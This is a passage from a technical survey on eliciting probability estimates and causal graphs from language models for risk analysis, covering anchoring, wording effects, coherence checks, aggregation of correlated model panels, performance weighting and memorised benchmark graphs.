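The first three models' answers depended on the source of the number, as they should. But a model that can already answer correctly has no reason to follow any anchor, and the intervals for the two least knowledgeable models are too wide to support a conclusion.

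Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, compared anchoring on known and unknown quantities in gpt-oss-120B. The anchoring index was exactly zero on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented commodities it was close to 1, compared with about 0.49 for people in the original research. Bose points out that this may be rational, since the anchor was the only information the model had. Still, an analyst who asks about an obscure component may get back little more than a number from the prompt.

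Whether a model resists an anchor seems to depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which confidently wrong models resisted anchors, while unsure models followed them even when their own answers were accurate.

However, a single published index is weak evidence for or against anchoring. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying the model, the system prompt, the questions, the distance of the anchor and the treatment of outliers. The indices ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring.

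### Base rates and remedies

Some numbers in a prompt ought to move the estimate. Suppose a self-test flags 90% of faulty sensors and 10% of sound ones. If 1% of all sensors are faulty, the probability that a flagged sensor is faulty is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083

If 30% of sensors are faulty, it is 0.79. A model that ignored the share of faulty sensors (the base rate) would be badly wrong in at least one of these cases.

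Jhang used these same rates in a set of test problems. When the prompt set the numbers out clearly, all the models answered almost perfectly, including the small Qwen3-8B. When a story contained the numbers, the average error was 0.07 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, and 26 points for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off. In 14 of its 32 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen3-8B repeated one of the relevant percentages from the story instead of combining them.

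Asking for step-by-step arithmetic reduced this error the most, from an average of 5.1 points to 0.8 across four models. Asking for five candidate answers raised the average to 7.8, and asking for a weight on each candidate raised it to 10.5.

Remedies for irrelevant anchors have worked less well. Huang, Bie and colleagues tried several on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which were anchored on 35% and 40% of questions. Telling the models to think carefully raised both figures slightly, and asking them to refine their answers raised them to 38% and 48%. The most successful prompt, which asked the model to set out its own standard for a good answer before answering, lowered Llama's figure to 25% but made no real difference to Qwen's. Jhang also cites a study by Lou and Sun in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models both with step-by-step reasoning and with an instruction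 to ignore the anchor.

The procedure a model follows may matter more than the choice of model. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) examined AI judges in wargames, in which a player states the odds that an action will succeed and the judge sets its difficulty. A correlation of −1 would mean that the judge had only restated the player's odds. Under a procedure that combined fixed rules with judgement, the correlation was −0.93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.60 for Claude Opus 5. When the judge was free to use its own judgement, the correlations were −0.31 for Gemini and −0.14 for Claude. The player's odds may contain real information, so the ideal correlation isn't necessarily zero.

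The safest remedy for anchoring is to leave out any number the question doesn't need, as Hemming and colleagues did with their human participants. If the question needs a starting value, the analyst can rerun it with several different values and see how much the answers change with them.

### Wording, order and answer format

Wording can shift an estimate as much as numbers can. *OptimismBench* (2026) added one sentence of positive or negative context to forecasting questions. The gap between estimates for the two versions averaged 20.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for a Claude Sonnet model. Part of such a shift may be justified if the added sentence contains new information, but analysts should expect a vivid description of a hazard to affect the estimate.

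Other changes have no such justification. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reversed the order of two answer options for the decision model Jev. Jev gave the correct option an average probability of 93.6% when that option came first and 86.5% when it came second. Jhang described two groups either by their success rates or by the equivalent failure rates, and asked for the overall chance of success each time. The answers differed by 9.2 points on average. The gap disappeared when the prompt asked for the arithmetic.

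The scale and format of the answer also affect the probabilities that models give. Asking for a number from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, instead of 0 to 100, raised the average error on Jhang's probability problems by 7 to 12 points. In another experiment, the prompt stated that an outcome had already happened and then asked how likely it was. GPT-6.1 Sol always answered 100%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 75%, perhaps because it was estimating how predictable the outcome had been. Replacing the single answer with five weighted estimates helped Sonnet, raising its average to 79%, but hurt gpt-oss-120b, lowering its average from 93% to 82%.

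Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared asking related questions separately and together. They gave language models such as GPT-4o a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other locations, without letting the models reason first. In some runs they asked about each location in its own session, and in others they asked for all the heights in one reply. The heights given in one reply were more consistent with one another but agreed less well with the original points, because each new value built on the ones before it and carried their errors forward.

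The answers from the two procedures also reflected uncertainty differently. With separate questions, a warning that many curves could fit the points made the answers vary more, mainly where the data constrained the curve least. An unrelated warning about describing food had little effect. The relevant warning had a much smaller effect on joint replies. An analyst who asks for a whole probability table at once may therefore get neat numbers that understate the model's uncertainty.

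Hints about the shape of the curve acted like a prior, improving the predictions when they named the right type of curve and worsening them when they named the wrong one. A prompt could likewise worsen predictions by describing a component as wearing out with age when its failures are random. The differences also affected decisions. When Lei and Cooper used the predictions to choose which design to try next, separate questions generally led to better choices, including in a battery-design problem with GPT-5.4.

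One defence is to vary the wording and pool the results. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) elicited beliefs about three claims in each subject by asking which of two was more plausible. It used every pair, both display orders, nine versions of the prompt and three phrasings of the claims, for a total of 162 questions per subject. Pooling prevents any one wording from deciding the result, but the analyst should still report how much the answers varied.

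### Role instructions

The expert personas in the comparisons with human panels had only modest effects, but personas that describe a temperament can have much larger ones. Bose adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several other participants all give the same wrong answer to an easy question before the subject replies. When the prompt named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B went along with the group in 0.4% of trials. Adding a sentence that described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony raised this to 46%. For gpt-oss-120B, naming the experiment without any persona raised conformity from 0% to 83%.

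Bose notes that the persona sentence comes close to an instruction to agree, so the result may only show that the model follows instructions. That is still a problem for a simulated panel whose members see one another's estimates, because a persona described as a good team player could give up a correct minority view as a result of that description.

### Three conditions for coherent probabilities

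The first condition is that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one. Jhang cites 2024 work by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths in which language models broke such rules, though larger models broke them less. The 9-point gap between success rates and failure rates is a related error, since the models only had to subtract each failure rate from one.

The second condition is that the probability of two things both being true can't be higher than the probability of either one alone. Jhang wrote 20 character sketches, such as one of a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz. In separate sessions, the models estimated the probability that Tomasz drives a truck for a living, and the probability that he drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Averaged over the sketches, Qwen3-8B gave the conjunction a probability 13 points higher than the single event, and gpt-oss-120b gave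 it one 10 points higher. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the conjunction a slightly lower probability than the single event. Asking for all the probabilities in one reply removed the average error for both weaker models.

Averages can hide individual violations, but these also seem rarer in language models than in people. Jhang cites a 2026 comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements broke the rule, compared with 58.5% of human judgements. In *OptimismBench*, the violation rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Sonnet to 8.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku.

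Good results on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tested Jev on two versions of a conjunction problem about a person's occupation and activism. Jev answered correctly all 500 times with the original wording, but wrongly all 500 times with an edited one. The original closely resembles a famous example from psychology, so Jev may have recognised it.

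Models that do well on conjunctions can fail other checks. *OptimismBench* tested whether estimates moved in the right direction as the evidence grew stronger, and 30 to 47% of the estimates reversed at some point. Some of the simulated cybersecurity experts in the ransomware study made the same kind of error.

The third condition, the martingale condition, concerns updating. It applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as repeated tests of identical sensors. Let p be the probability that the next test fails. Let p₁ be the model's new estimate if that test does fail, and p₀ its new estimate if the test succeeds. Then

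p = p × p₁ + (1 − p) × p₀

The expected next prediction has to equal the present one, so p = p·p₁ + (1 − p)·p₀, where p is the present probability of an event and p₁ and p₀ are the next predictions after the event does or doesn't occur. A Beta(1, 9) prior gives p = 0.1, p₁ = 2/11 and p₀ = 1/11, and the right-hand side is 0.1. If a language model answered 0.1, 0.4 and 0.09, the right-hand side would be 0.121. No prior could produce those three answers, so the analyst couldn't treat them as a consistent set of beliefs.

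Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested this condition in 2024 and found that language models violated it when they learned from examples in a prompt. Hobor and colleagues cite later work by Chlon and colleagues, who concluded that models come close to Bayesian updating on average over many orderings of the data, but not for any single ordering. Lei and Cooper also found that reordering the same observations could change the final prediction. If the evidence is a list of test results or incidents, the analyst can therefore ask several times, shuffling the list each time, and average the answers.

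### Incoherent answers in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can hide incoherent answers, because it uses only some of them. Suppose a language model gives a sensor a 0.02 probability of failing and, in a separate session, a 0.95 probability of working. The usual fix is to divide both by their sum, 0.97, which gives a failure probability of 0.021. This is close to the first answer and far from the 0.05 implied by the second, though there is no good reason to favor the first. If a protection system fails only when two independent sensors fail, its failure probability is 0.0004 using the first answer and 0.0025 using the second, about six times as high.

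The problem is worse when variables depend on one another. Add a power supply that feeds both sensors, and suppose the language model gives these four answers:

- the power supply fails with probability 0.02
- a sensor fails with probability 0.9 if the power supply has failed
- a sensor fails with probability 0.01 if the power supply is working
- a sensor fails with probability 0.01 overall

Each answer looks reasonable, but the first three imply an overall probability of

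0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.028

The network needs only the first three answers, so it would run without a warning, and the analyst would never notice that they conflict with the fourth. It would calculate a failure probability of about 0.016 for the protection system, almost all of it from the power supply.

If the analyst trusts the overall figure of 0.01 instead, perhaps because it matches test records, and keeps the first two answers, the third has to be

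(0.01 − 0.02 × 0.9) / 0.98 = −0.008

A probability can't be negative, so at least one of the answers must change. If only the supply's failure probability is wrong, its correct value is at most 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. The extra question shows that there is an error but not which answer is wrong, and asking it of a language model takes almost no effort.

### Iterated in-context learning

All these tests use probabilities that the model states. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to recover a prior from a model's predictions instead. They adapted a method that psychologists use with people. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, the procedure was:

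1. Tell the model a man's current age and ask for his total lifespan.
2. Draw a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan.
3. Ask again about a man of that age, without showing the earlier answers.
4. Repeat, and keep the last prediction.

The experiment used 100 such chains of 12 rounds each. If each prediction is a random draw from the model's posterior, the chain alternates between drawing data given a hypothesis and drawing a hypothesis given the data. The effect of the starting value then fades, and the predictions come to follow the prior.

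The recovered priors looked similar to people's for film takings, baking times and several other everyday quantities, although Zhu and Griffiths could compare them with the human results only by eye. GPT-4 did better than people on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, whose length people tend to overestimate. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether a recovered prior could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about causes and effects. The recovered prior predicted these answers only slightly better than a flat prior did, with correlations of 0.86 against 0.85 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 against 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

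They did not compare the recovered priors with direct answers to the same questions, so it is unclear whether the two methods agree. Results for coins suggest that they may not. The model in *LLM-Prior* returned a distribution that peaked at 0.5 when asked directly about a coin described as probably fair. The iterated method recovered a U-shaped prior from GPT-4 for a coin's chance of heads, with most of the probability near 0 and 1. The models and the descriptions differed, so this isn't a fair test.

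The method may also have produced the U shape. In each round, GPT-4 was given ten tosses and estimated the coin's chance of heads, and that estimate was used to generate the next ten tosses. A model that only repeated the observed share of heads would eventually get ten heads or ten tails, and every later round would be the same, whatever its prior. The method requires the estimates to be random draws from the model's posterior, and the violations of the martingale condition are evidence that language models don't reliably produce such draws.

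Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to events that GPT-4 tends not to predict when asked directly. The median year was 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These dates can't yet be checked, and indirect elicitation alone doesn't give a risk analyst reason to prefer them to direct answers.

### Language models in the SHELF protocol

In a trial in the summer of 2025, ten language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the individual judgements that human experts make under SHELF. They estimated the length of the largest living giant squid and how far UK mortality would fall if fine-particle air pollution met the World Health Organization's guideline. Each model answered both questions five times and had to rely on a supplied evidence dossier.

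All ten models gave coherent first judgements with sensible reasons. Their final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres, a spread that human experts might also produce. When they had to check and revise their numbers, about half the models sometimes made a change that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. For example, a model might give reasons for raising the probability of very large values and then lower its upper quartile.

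The trial had only two questions and no accuracy scores, so it can't be used to rank the models or establish whether the revisions made the estimates worse. But it gives an analyst reason to keep the first answer and to compare the direction of every revision with the argument given for it. A program can check the order of the quartiles, but someone has to read the explanation to notice that a number moved the wrong way.

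## Combining several language-model estimates

Asking a language model the same question many times, or asking several models, and averaging the answers is an easy way to reduce errors that the answers don't share, but it doesn't remove the errors they have in common. If every answer puts a sensor's failure probability too low for the same reason, the average will also be too low, however many answers it includes.

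### Effective panel size

Suppose a panel has n members, each pair of members has errors with correlation ρ, and every member's errors have a variance of 1 across questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which deals with choosing models to combine, uses a convenient way to write errors of this kind:

error of member j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

Here U is a shared error, the same for every member, and ξⱼ is member j's own independent error. Averaging leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the rest by n:

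variance of the average = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n = (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of n independent members would have a variance of 1/n, so the panel is worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. Five members whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so no number of such members is worth more than 1.25. Calleo's correction for related seed questions rests on the same idea.

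Suppose each member's estimate of a failure probability is typically wrong by a factor of three. Averaging five estimates on a logarithmic scale would reduce the typical error to a factor of 1.6 if their errors were independent, but only to 2.7 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. An analyst who assumed independence in the second case would report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

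The formula assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If all the members tend to guess too low, that bias adds to the error the formula gives, and a larger panel does not reduce it.

### Error correlation between models

Much of the early evidence came from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel therefore tends to reduce the variety of its answers.

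*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how strongly errors in numerical estimates are correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. On a logarithmic scale, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the answers had not shared an error on each question.

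After subtracting a model's average error on a question, Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no correlation between the remaining errors. The repeated answers therefore varied at random, but around the wrong value. For example, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, although this tendency explained only about 17% of the shared error.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5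 independent judges, and the same kind of calculation gave 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators.

Forecasts appear to be even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from chance in the outcomes, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two perfect forecasters of a coin toss would both say 50% and have identical errors every time, even though neither had made a mistake. All three models also gave "yes" too high a probability on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove that shared bias.

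| Estimates combined | Correlation | Number | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, Fermi questions (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 30 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Different models, Fermi questions (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 30 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Three models, event forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 3 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Nine models, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.39 | 9 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

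The rows use different definitions of error, so they don't show which task has the most independent answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested fairly small models with reasoning modes turned off. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026.

Conventional models have this problem too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 that forecast COVID-19 in the United States. If the models had been unbiased and independent, combining them should have improved accuracy by 97%, but it improved accuracy by 34%.

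### Sampling, personas, base models and evidence

Repeated sampling provides the least variety. Raising the temperature makes the answers differ more but doesn't by itself make their average more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models, the typical spread of the answers roughly quadrupled, while the error of a ten-answer average changed by about 1% at most. Repetition is still useful where a model's answers vary a lot between attempts. On 15 questions about how many objects fit in a container, averaging 30 answers reduced one model's error by 22%.

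Using different personas adds some variety, but less than using different models. In their repeat of the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per question between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 between models given the same persona. When they repeated the malware study with five identical "superforecaster" personas in place of the five security specialists, the panel's estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. These figures measure only disagreement, and two models that disagree can both be far from the truth.

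Combining base models has a measurable but limited benefit. For five models of similar accuracy, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mixed team's error was 6.6% lower than the average for single-model teams. The mixed team was no better than a team made up only of its best member. They then scored all 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none was significantly better than the most accurate model alone. Mixing is most useful when the analyst doesn't know which model is best for the question, as is usual with an unmeasured failure probability.

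Giving members different methods might also help. When Fortuna and Bertalanič told each member to break the problem down in a different way, the team's error fell by 4.6%, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested.

Varying the evidence could correct errors that other kinds of variety do not, since models trained on similar text may all lack the same fact. But extra evidence does not always improve estimates. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), searching a news archive raised scores in 48 of 72 combinations of model and subject, and adding web search increased that count to 60, but every model still did worse with search in at least one subject. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, also found that news articles improved forecasts in some subjects and harmed them in others, partly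 because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events.

The analyst could give one panel member the maintenance records, another the manufacturer's tests and a third the incident reports. The members' errors would probably be less alike, but each estimate would rest on less evidence. None of these studies tested whether such a panel does better than one in which every member is given all three sources.

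### Narrowing after feedback

Panelists give more similar answers after seeing one another's. In the ransomware study, the difference between personas on the same model fell from 2.4 points to 0.5 after one round of feedback. The difference between base models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4, because each panel received feedback only from its own members.

The narrowing is easy to mistake for growing certainty. Suppose five panelists estimate a sensor's failure probability at 0.004, 0.008, 0.010, 0.012 and 0.016. After learning that the average is 0.010, each moves three quarters of the way towards it. The estimates then range from 0.0085 to 0.0115, a quarter of the original range, but the average is still 0.010. If the true value is 0.03, the average is off by 0.02 both before and after the revision, even though the closer agreement makes the panel look much surer.

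Fortuna and Bertalanič found nearly this pattern. After two rounds in which five copies of a model saw one another's answers, the typical spread of the answers had fallen by 93%, but the variance of the error the copies shared on each question had fallen by less than 1%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on at least half the questions.

The teams did become slightly more accurate, but probably because they had another attempt, not because of the discussion. In a second set of runs, some copies saw only their own previous answers before revising them. Their accuracy improved at least as much, but their answers spread further apart, so the teams' agreement came from seeing each other's answers.

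Feedback can help when it passes on a fact or exposes a misreading, as it did for the people who had misjudged the number of starfish on a reef. The analyst can check for this by reading the reasons each member gives for revising its estimate. A revision may be an improvement if it cites a new fact, but it adds no information if it cites only the group average. This supports Lorenz and Fritz's advice to judge uncertainty by the spread of the first-round estimates.

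### Model crowds in forecasting

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on each of 31 yes/no questions and could not distinguish the accuracy of these medians from that of a crowd of 925 people. However, 31 questions are too few to reveal modest differences. Later researchers studied which models to combine.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of five forecasts on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The forecasts came from five models, and the paper tried every combination with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but replacing it lowered the combined score the most,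 by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar.

Aitchison and colleagues explain this with an identity for squared errors:

error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members around their average

If two forecasts give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.36, which average 0.50. The average forecast of 0.3 has a squared error of 0.49, which equals that average minus the spread of 0.01. More disagreement isn't always better, because a change that increases the spread can increase the members' average error by just as much. The ranking of the teams is also uncertain, since Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same questions, without confidence intervals.

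Averaging can also give poor estimates when the individual models are too inaccurate. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, about events on a prediction market, without letting them search. On the 94 questions settled after every model's training had ended, the plain average of their estimates had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

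### Performance weighting of language models

If some models are reliably better than others, an analyst could weight them by their scores on seed questions, as Cooke's method does with experts. Zheng and Zhang (2026) tried a version of this in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They asked models for probabilities on multiple-choice questions and used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds. They replaced Cooke's statistical accuracy score with the average logarithm of the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

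With three strong models, the weighted panel answered 88.0% of the harder benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 86.0% for the equally weighted panel and 87.8% for the best single model. With seven models of mixed quality, weighting raised the panel's accuracy more, from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best single model scored 88.0%. Weighting mainly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy. Kohli similarly found that established weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even when they could use the correct answers.

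Weights that reward only accuracy can undervalue a model whose errors differ from those of the other models. Douven fitted weights to 160 older questions and tested them on the 94 newer ones, where they improved the Brier score from 0.313 to 0.241. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but not with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative, which Cooke's weights can never be, so a high probability from one of those nine models lowered the combined forecast. Fitted weights are also fragile, and these beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, though by large margins on some of them.

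Models that score well on one set of questions do not always score well on another. Douven compared the models' ranking on the original 208 questions with their ranking on the 94 newer ones and found a correlation of only 0.53, even though the two sets shared 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, while the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Many of the older events happened before the newer models' training ended, so those models may have remembered the outcomes. An analyst who used such questions to set weights would partly reward memorisation.

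Performance also varies by topic. Average scores in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* ranged from 49.1 for culture to 63.2 for health. Weighting suffers only if the order of the models changes between subjects, because a subject that is equally hard for every model leaves their relative weights unchanged. In the seven-model panel, Zheng and Zhang got 87.8% accuracy with separate weights for each subject and 87.0% with a single weight per model. Separate weights also need more seeds, doing slightly worse than single weights with five per subject and slightly better with 50.

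Seed questions for a failure-probability panel should therefore ask for the same kind of quantity, in the same format, as the real questions. The answers must not appear in the models' training data or in anything the models can search. As with human experts, the seed questions should not ask about outcomes that share a common cause, such as one bad batch from a factory.

Cooke's formula can exaggerate small differences between models when there are many seeds, and language models can answer hundreds. Suppose two models' 90% intervals contain 80% and 75% of the true values, with the misses divided evenly between the two ends. With 40 seeds, their statistical accuracies are about 0.31 and 0.06, a fivefold difference. With 200 seeds and the same coverage, both fall below 0.001 and the ratio is about 10,000, so nearly all the weight goes to the slightly better model. The adjustment that Calleo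 studied, which treats the number of seeds as smaller than it is, would reduce this gap. A proper score averaged over the questions, like Zheng and Zhang's, avoids the problem.

None of these studies applied Cooke's own score to percentiles from language models. Such a test would have to deal with panels in which every model is overconfident, a problem that weighting alone cannot correct.

### Panels of humans and models

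A language model could be a valuable addition to a human panel if its mistakes differed from theirs. Suppose five human experts have errors that correlate at 0.2, in the middle of the range Spiro cites. Together they are as informative as 2.8 independent experts. Suppose five instances of one model then join the panel, each as accurate as a human expert, and their errors correlate at 0.9 with one another and at 0.2 with each human's.

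If all ten members get equal weight, the panel's effective size falls to 2.4, because the five model instances get half the weight but provide little more information than one would. If the analyst first averages the instances and counts that average as one of six members, the effective size rises to 3.0. That gain disappears once the correlation between the model's errors and each human's exceeds about 0.3.

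Nobody knows the real correlation for safety questions, but it may well be higher than 0.2, because models learn from what people write. Spiro compared the topics on which models and human forecasters tended to guess too high or too low. For questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns correlated at 0.87. This evidence is weak, because there were only five topics and the correlation for later questions was −0.28.

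Human experts can also lose their independence by consulting a model before they answer. Spiro tested for this among forecasters on Metaculus. After ChatGPT's release, their combined forecasts shifted significantly towards the models' predictions, but they were also moving towards the true outcomes. After Spiro adjusted for that movement, the remaining shift towards the models was not significant, though the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. In a panel of experts and models, the experts should therefore record their own estimates before they see the model's, and say whether they consulted a model.

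The ransomware project came close to using a mixed panel of human and simulated experts. Murray and colleagues ran the two panels separately and had one human expert check all the simulated estimates across nine attack scenarios for implausible values. Such a review can catch gross errors, but the reviewer sees the model's estimate first and may anchor on it, so the review adds less independent information than asking the same expert for an estimate beforehand.

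## Causal graphs tested against expert-built graphs

A Bayesian network with the wrong arrows is of little use, even if its probabilities are good. Nobody knows the true causal graph of most real systems, so researchers usually test language models against graphs drawn by experts. They give the model the variables' names and count how many of the experts' arrows it reproduces.

### Ways of eliciting a graph

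*Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares pairwise questions with other ways of eliciting a graph from GPT-4o-mini. One test used a graph of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease, for which asking about every pair took 55 requests.

Breadth-first search needs at most 12 requests for the same graph. The analyst first asks which variables have no causes on the list, then takes these one at a time and asks what each affects directly. Each variable named as an effect joins the queue for the same question. In the two-sensor example, the model should name both sensors as effects of the power supply, then the protection system as an effect of each sensor. The search never revisits an earlier answer, so one mistake can spoil the whole graph. In one run, GPT-4o-mini listed every variable as having no causes,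 which left a graph with no arrows.

A causal order is a list in which every cause comes before its effects. It requires less knowledge than a graph. For example, an expert can place the power supply before the protection system without knowing whether an arrow joins them directly. *Causal Order* (2023) analyses an imperfect expert who judges three variables pair by pair. If the expert has already said that A causes C and C causes B, the ban on loops rules out an arrow from B to A. When all 25 loop-free graphs of three variables are equally likely, this makes a mistake on the last pair less likely than usual. But an order shows only which arrows are possible. Four variables in a known order allow six arrows, and the analyst needs data or more questions to choose among them.

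In Nagesh and colleagues' own method, the language model proposes three whole graphs, and a program keeps the two that score best on simple rules about loops and the number of arrows. The model then merges and edits these two, and the program drops any arrow that would close a loop. This takes three requests, regardless of the number of variables.

### Precision, recall and structural Hamming distance

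Three of the usual scores compare the proposed arrows with those in the reference graph:

precision = correct arrows / proposed arrows

recall = correct arrows / reference arrows

F1 = 2 × correct arrows / (proposed arrows + reference arrows)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and equals 1 only for a perfect match. The structural Hamming distance is the number of missing, extra or reversed arrows, so lower is better.

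In one run of the whole-graph method, GPT-4o-mini proposed 18 arrows for the Alzheimer's graph, and 14 of them were among the reference graph's 19. Precision was 0.78, recall 0.74 and F1 0.76. Five arrows were missing and four were wrong, but one of the wrong arrows was a missing arrow reversed. The distance counts a reversal as one error, so it was 8 rather than 9.

Very different kinds of mistake can also produce similar F1 scores. When asked about each pair of variables in Child, a 20-variable graph for diagnosing heart disease in newborns, the same model proposed 134 arrows, including 18 of the graph's 25. Its recall was 0.72, its precision 0.13 and its F1 0.23. A graph with just three arrows, all correct, would have had nearly the same F1.

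### Early optimism and "causal parrots"

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models could identify causal relationships from the names of variables, without any data. *Causal Modelling Agents* (Abdulaal, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues, 2024) credits this early work with the best results up to then on several causal benchmarks. Conventional methods rely on patterns in data, which often don't show which of two correlated variables is the cause. A language model may be able to supply the answer from its training text.

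In the same year, Matej Zečević and colleagues objected that language models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text without reasoning about causes. Repetition isn't necessarily a problem for an analyst, because a graph repeated from thorough and accurate documentation will also be accurate. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, agree that recalling known relationships could save scientists work. The objection matters more for a new system that no text describes. It also applies to the benchmarks, because a model that has memorised the reference graph will do better on the test than on an analyst's own problem.

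### Memorised benchmark graphs

Most early tests used graphs from a public collection called bnlearn, many of them from the 1990s. One of the most popular is Asia, which has eight variables and eight arrows and links smoking and a visit to Asia to lung diseases and their symptoms. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether language models such as GPT-4 had memorised these graphs. They asked for:

- the variables, given the graph's name and some or none of the variables
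- the arrows, given the name, all the variables and some or none of the arrows
- the rest of the graph, given part of it

The model listed all 20 variables of the Child graph from its name alone, a list nobody could work out by reasoning. Given only the variables, it reproduced every arrow in the small Asia, Cancer and Earthquake graphs, but its F1 was between 0.36 and 0.49 on the larger Child, Insurance and Alarm graphs.

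The arrow test is weaker evidence of memorisation than the variable test, because someone who knows medicine could draw much of the Asia graph from its variable names. Some results were also erratic. When the prompt included a quarter of Child's variables, the F1 for listing the rest fell from 1.00 to 0.11. Still, the evidence of memorisation is strong enough to treat a high score on a small public graph as a poor guide to performance on a new one.

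### Four newer expert graphs

Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs published after 2021 and tested a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended that year. The first is the Alzheimer's graph, which Abdulaal and colleagues built with five experts. Two others came from workshops with medical experts and describe how COVID-19 affects breathing and how it damages other organs. The fourth describes bus delays in Stockholm. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these delays, so the reference consists of ten arrows that experts said must exist.

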